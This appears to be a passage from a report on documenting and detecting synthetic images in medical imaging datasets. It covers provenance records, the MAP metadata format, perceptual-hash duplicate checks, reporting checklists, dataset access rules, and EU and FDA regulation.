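A dataset record should list the hospitals, exam dates, scanners, rules for including patients and every processing step. To guard against contamination, it should also state, for each image, whether it is synthetic and, if so, which generator and version made it. The two tables show a short record for an invented collection of 1,800 chest X-rays.

| Item | Entry |
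|---|---|
| Source | Emergency departments of Hospitals A and B, directly from their picture archives |
| Exam dates | January 2021 to December 2024 |
| Scanners | Two models at A and one at B (separate list by image) |
| Inclusion rules | First frontal X-ray of each adult; no scans from other hospitals |
| Contents | 1,000 real X-rays, 100 of them with pneumothorax; 800 synthetic X-rays, all with pneumothorax |
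| Labels | Radiologists' reports for real images; prompts for synthetic ones, checked by one radiologist |
| Processing | Patient details removed; images resized to 1,024 pixels and saved as PNG |
| Earlier datasets used | None |
| Not known | Whether Hospital B used AI noise reduction before March 2022 |

| Image | Origin | Patient | Software and version | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | Scanner | P001 | None | |
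| 0002 | Scanner, then AI noise reduction | P002 | Denoiser 2.3 | Original at Hospital A |
| 0003 | Scanner; AI processing unknown | P003 | Unknown | |
| 1001 | Generator, text only | None | Generator X 1.4 | Prompt 17 |
| 1002 | Generator, image-conditioned | P001 | Generator X 1.4 | Image 0001 and prompt 18 |

This collection has the same mix as the earlier example in which a model learned to treat synthetic images as diseased. The record lets a developer see and correct the problem. Image 1002 has the patient code P001 because it reuses that patient's anatomy, so a developer who splits the data by patient will keep it in the same subset as image 0001.

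Recording the generator's version number helps if someone later discovers a fault, such as a tendency to draw chest tubes or a hidden trigger. Users could then remove the images from version 1.4, for example, and keep the rest. Writing "unknown" is clearer than leaving a field blank, because people may take a blank to mean that an image is real.

The record should also list a checksum for each file, so users can tell whether the images still match their entries. A contributor can still lie, but a false entry names a hospital and a year, which a suspicious curator can check against the scanner's logs.

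### The MAP profile

Records are hardest to keep when people build datasets from other datasets. Kirchhoff and colleagues designed a format called MAP (Metadata for Aggregation and Provenance) for this case. Each MAP record is a small JSON file, a text file that software can read, and curators can fill it in through an online form.

MAP has two levels. For the whole collection, the curators give its identifiers, the datasets it contains, the overlaps they looked for and how they handled duplicates. For each dataset, they state whether they used all or part of it, what it derives from, how they changed the images, and its license and citation.

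In the earlier example, a synthetic CT scan passed from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon (MSD) to AbdomenCT-1K and then to CADS. If each dataset had a MAP file, the CADS file would point to AbdomenCT-1K, and the AbdomenCT-1K file would point to MSD. Software could follow this chain in seconds, whereas a person now has to work it out from file names and papers.

The chain would lead the developer to MSD's documentation but would not by itself reveal the synthetic scan. MAP describes datasets, not single images, and Kirchhoff and colleagues mention no field for synthetic content in their main description of it. A curator could still note such content under the changes made to the images. The metadata scheme that Tang and colleagues propose for merging datasets has 16 key fields, such as body part, task, license and storage size, but the only obvious place to mention synthetic images is a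 free-text field called "notes". A required field for synthetic content, with the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown", would be a small addition to either scheme.

### What the hash database can find

Kirchhoff and colleagues also published about 526,000 perceptual hashes, the short codes they used to find duplicate scans in public datasets. Curators can compute the codes for their own scans and compare them with the published ones without sending anyone the images.

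The full method divides a scan into 4,096 blocks, but eight are enough to show how it works. Suppose their brightness values are 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. The median is 45, so the code is 00001111, with a 1 for each block above the median. Doubling the brightness of the whole scan also doubles the median, so the code stays the same. A scan of another patient might have the values 50, 20, 70, 40, 10, 80, 30 and 60. The median is again 45, but the code is 10100101, which differs from the first in four of the eight positions.

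In the real system, two scans count as duplicates if their codes differ in at most 100 of the 4,096 positions, or 2.4%. Two unrelated codes would differ in about half the positions. Codes for scans of the same body part differ in fewer because the scans have a similar layout, but the researchers' visual checks confirmed that codes from different patients rarely differ in 100 positions or fewer.

The database can't identify a newly generated scan because it normally contains no patient with the same anatomy. The code of a real scan from a new hospital would also match nothing, so only a match is informative. The database also covers only 3D scans, so it can't help with chest X-rays, which most research on synthetic scans has used.

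It might be more useful against lesion editing. In a chest CT, each block is roughly 2 cm wide, so adding a 1 cm tumor would change few, if any, of the 4,096 positions. The edited scan would match its original if the original was in the database. Nobody appears to have tested this. The codes don't reveal which scan came first, so a curator who deletes one of each matching pair could keep the edited scan and discard the real one. Subtracting one scan from the other would show where they differ.

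### Reporting standards

The clearest published request for information on synthetic data comes from STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health datasets. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the project's 29 recommendations, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Eighteen are for dataset curators, including one that the documentation should state whether any of the data are synthetic and, if so, why the curators used synthetic data and how they made it. Alderman and colleagues point out that curators can introduce bias by adding synthetic data even with good intentions, for example to make up for a shortage of patients from some group.

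Other recommendations cover most items in the first table above, including the origin of the data, the sampling method and the devices used. The project also distinguishes a dataset's origin, where the data were first produced, from its source datasets, the existing collections it was copied from. People who use a re-uploaded dataset often know the source dataset at best.

These recommendations have two weaknesses as a defense against contamination. Curators could follow the one on synthetic data by stating, for example, that 800 images are synthetic without identifying which ones, and compliance is voluntary. Alderman and colleagues describe the recommendations as prompts for inquiry, not a checklist, and leave funders and regulators to decide whether to make them compulsory. *Data Fit for Health Equity* (2025) adds that the project framed them to be useful to medical device regulators.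 No published study appears to have measured how many datasets follow them.

CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI are checklists for people writing papers about models. The 2024 version of CLAIM has 44 items, according to *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease* (2026). Both checklists include items on where the data came from and which patients the researchers included, but neither appears to have one specifically on synthetic images. TRIPOD+AI has an item on methods for balancing rare and common outcomes, which should lead authors to describe synthetic cases they added on purpose. It can't help authors who don't know their dataset contains synthetic images.

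Several reviews have measured compliance with CLAIM. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity* (2026) found that 34 imaging studies followed 71% of the checklist on average. At least 90% reported their data sources, but only 24% described how they removed patients' identifying details, and 32% tested their model on external data. A smaller review of AI for dental implants, *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026), found average compliance of 73.3%. Its studies consistently reported their data sources, but none did external testing. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* (2025) scored 325 studies, which averaged 19.8 out of 38 points for their methods sections.

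The high scores for data sources offer limited reassurance, because a paper can satisfy that item by naming a source even if nobody can trace the data to it, as several papers on the Kaggle stroke tables did. The low scores for external testing matter more, because an internal test can hide the effects of contamination.

### Access rules and journals

Some datasets are much harder to obtain than others. Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, describe the rules for several collections of chest X-rays:

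| Collection | How a developer gets it |
|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Completes a training course on data use |
| PadChest | Applies through the official website |
| MIDRC, a US collection begun during the COVID-19 pandemic | Downloads the open part; a second part is withheld |
| Children's X-rays from Guangzhou | Downloads them from Kaggle |

PhysioNet, the site that distributes MIMIC-CXR, also makes users sign an agreement not to pass the images on. Its rules control who can download the data, not whether the images are real, which depends on the Boston hospital that exported them. The rules still help indirectly, because most users work from the original release, and anyone who finds MIMIC-CXR images on another site knows that the copy is unauthorized and may differ from the original.

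On Kaggle and Hugging Face, anyone with an account can publish a dataset, and the uploader writes the description. This doesn't make every dataset there unreliable. Matsuo and colleagues, for example, can name the medical center that released the Guangzhou set of 5,863 images. Copies made by other users are a greater risk, because neither site appears to require uploaders to state whether a dataset contains synthetic images. It can also be hard to get a bad dataset removed. Kaggle took down the stroke photographs only after a copyright complaint.

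MIDRC withholds part of its collection from developers, which suggests another kind of control. Developers can't train on scans they never receive, and nobody can add images to a withheld set without the curators' knowledge. Testing models on such a set could reveal damage done by synthetic training images, provided that the curators had traced its scans to real exams, but it would not keep synthetic images out of training data.

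Many journals require authors to state where readers can find the data behind a paper. *Scientific Reports* has such a rule, and it still published the stroke model paper that it later retracted. It is much easier for an editor to check that the statement exists than to check that the dataset is what the authors believe it to be.

The other rules concern figures. In June 2023, *Nature* announced that it would not publish images made wholly or partly with generative AI, except in articles about AI. If other journals did the same and authors obeyed, fewer synthetic scans would reach collections such as BIOMEDICA, which take their images from papers. But the exception covers papers about image generators, which are the most likely to contain synthetic scans. Luo's test with altered figures also suggested that journals can't rely on peer reviewers to catch authors who break the rule.

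### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has two articles that bear on synthetic training data. Article 10 covers the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include most diagnostic software because it is a medical device that needs outside approval. The company that puts such a system on the market must manage its training, validation and test data properly, including documenting how the data were collected and where they came from. The data must also be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

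A company that trained on an anonymous Kaggle copy of a dataset would struggle to meet these requirements. But Article 10 doesn't oblige companies to look for synthetic images, and a company might argue that naming a well-known public dataset is enough to document its origin. Article 10 also doesn't bind people who upload or merge datasets, or academics who build a model purely for research.

It also does not apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments that, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), make compliance easier for companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delays the rules for one group of high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. That group is a list of eight uses and mostly does not cover diagnostic software.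 Mills also gives a deadline of August 2028, presumably for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, since these had the later deadline in the original Act too. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time.

Until then, companies must follow the EU's existing rules for medical devices. Kirchhoff and colleagues note that these already emphasize documenting the data used to verify and validate a device. Those data determine whether a contaminated model's errors are detected.

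Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide systems for making synthetic images to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, and Mills reports that the amendments did not postpone it. It places no duty on people who train diagnostic models, but it should make more synthetic images detectable to them.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output as synthetic in a machine-readable form, but it doesn't require dataset curators to preserve the marks. Many would be lost or weakened when someone resized the images for training. The article also exempts software that does not substantially alter its input, and the maker of a program that removes noise from CT scans could claim that exemption. The Act does not cover generators that researchers develop and use only for science.

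The Act also requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose that it is one. But the Act defines a deepfake as something that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events, so an X-ray of a patient who never existed may not qualify.

### European health data

The European Health Data Space, a separate EU law, took effect in March 2025. It will let researchers and companies apply to a public body in each country for permission to use health data, including for training AI. They will work with the data inside a secure computer system and won't be able to take patients' records out of it. Most of these rules apply from March 2029.

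This could shorten the route from hospital to developer, with fewer chances for someone to copy, rename or mix the scans along the way. The public bodies must publish a catalog that gives the source and nature of each dataset. Datasets that received public funding will also need a quality label covering their documentation and any data merged into them. A hospital's synthetic scans could still reach developers unmarked if nobody had identified them in the archive, and AI-processed scans will almost certainly arrive unmarked.

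*Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* (Jiang, Domingues and Mendes, 2025) found no legal definition of synthetic data, so two hospitals could describe the same denoised CT scan differently without either breaking a rule.

They also describe uncertainty over how privacy law applies to synthetic images. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, data count as anonymous only if nobody could reasonably identify the person behind them. A generated scan that nearly copies a training image, as most of the brain CTs in Aydin's test did, might fail that standard. Anyone holding such images in a contaminated dataset could therefore be handling a patient's personal data without knowing it. This gives hospitals and companies a legal reason, in addition to accuracy, to record which generator made each image and what data that generator was trained on.

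### US device review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews finished devices, not datasets. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected, processed and labeled their training and test data, and keep the two sets independent. FDA guidance is advisory, so manufacturers may satisfy the law in another way. The FDA appears to have no guidance devoted to synthetic images in device submissions. In 2025, Khosravi and colleagues called for researchers, clinicians, ethicists and policy makers to develop guidelines for using synthetic images.

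A manufacturer that follows the draft would have to explain where its training scans came from, which could expose a dataset with no known source. But a manufacturer could describe a reputable public dataset in good faith without noticing that it contains a few hundred unmarked synthetic images. The requirement for independent test data is a stronger safeguard, as long as those scans come straight from hospitals and include enough patients with rare findings.

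*A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients* (2026), which is not an FDA document, proposes letting companies use synthetic patients as evidence. It recommends that companies show that their synthetic scans contain the right diagnostic features and no misleading ones, and that radiologists cannot tell the scans from real ones. The radiologist test is a reasonable check on quality, but scans that pass it are also the hardest to find if they later end up in a dataset of real scans. A company that used this test would therefore need to record the origin of each scan before sharing any of them.
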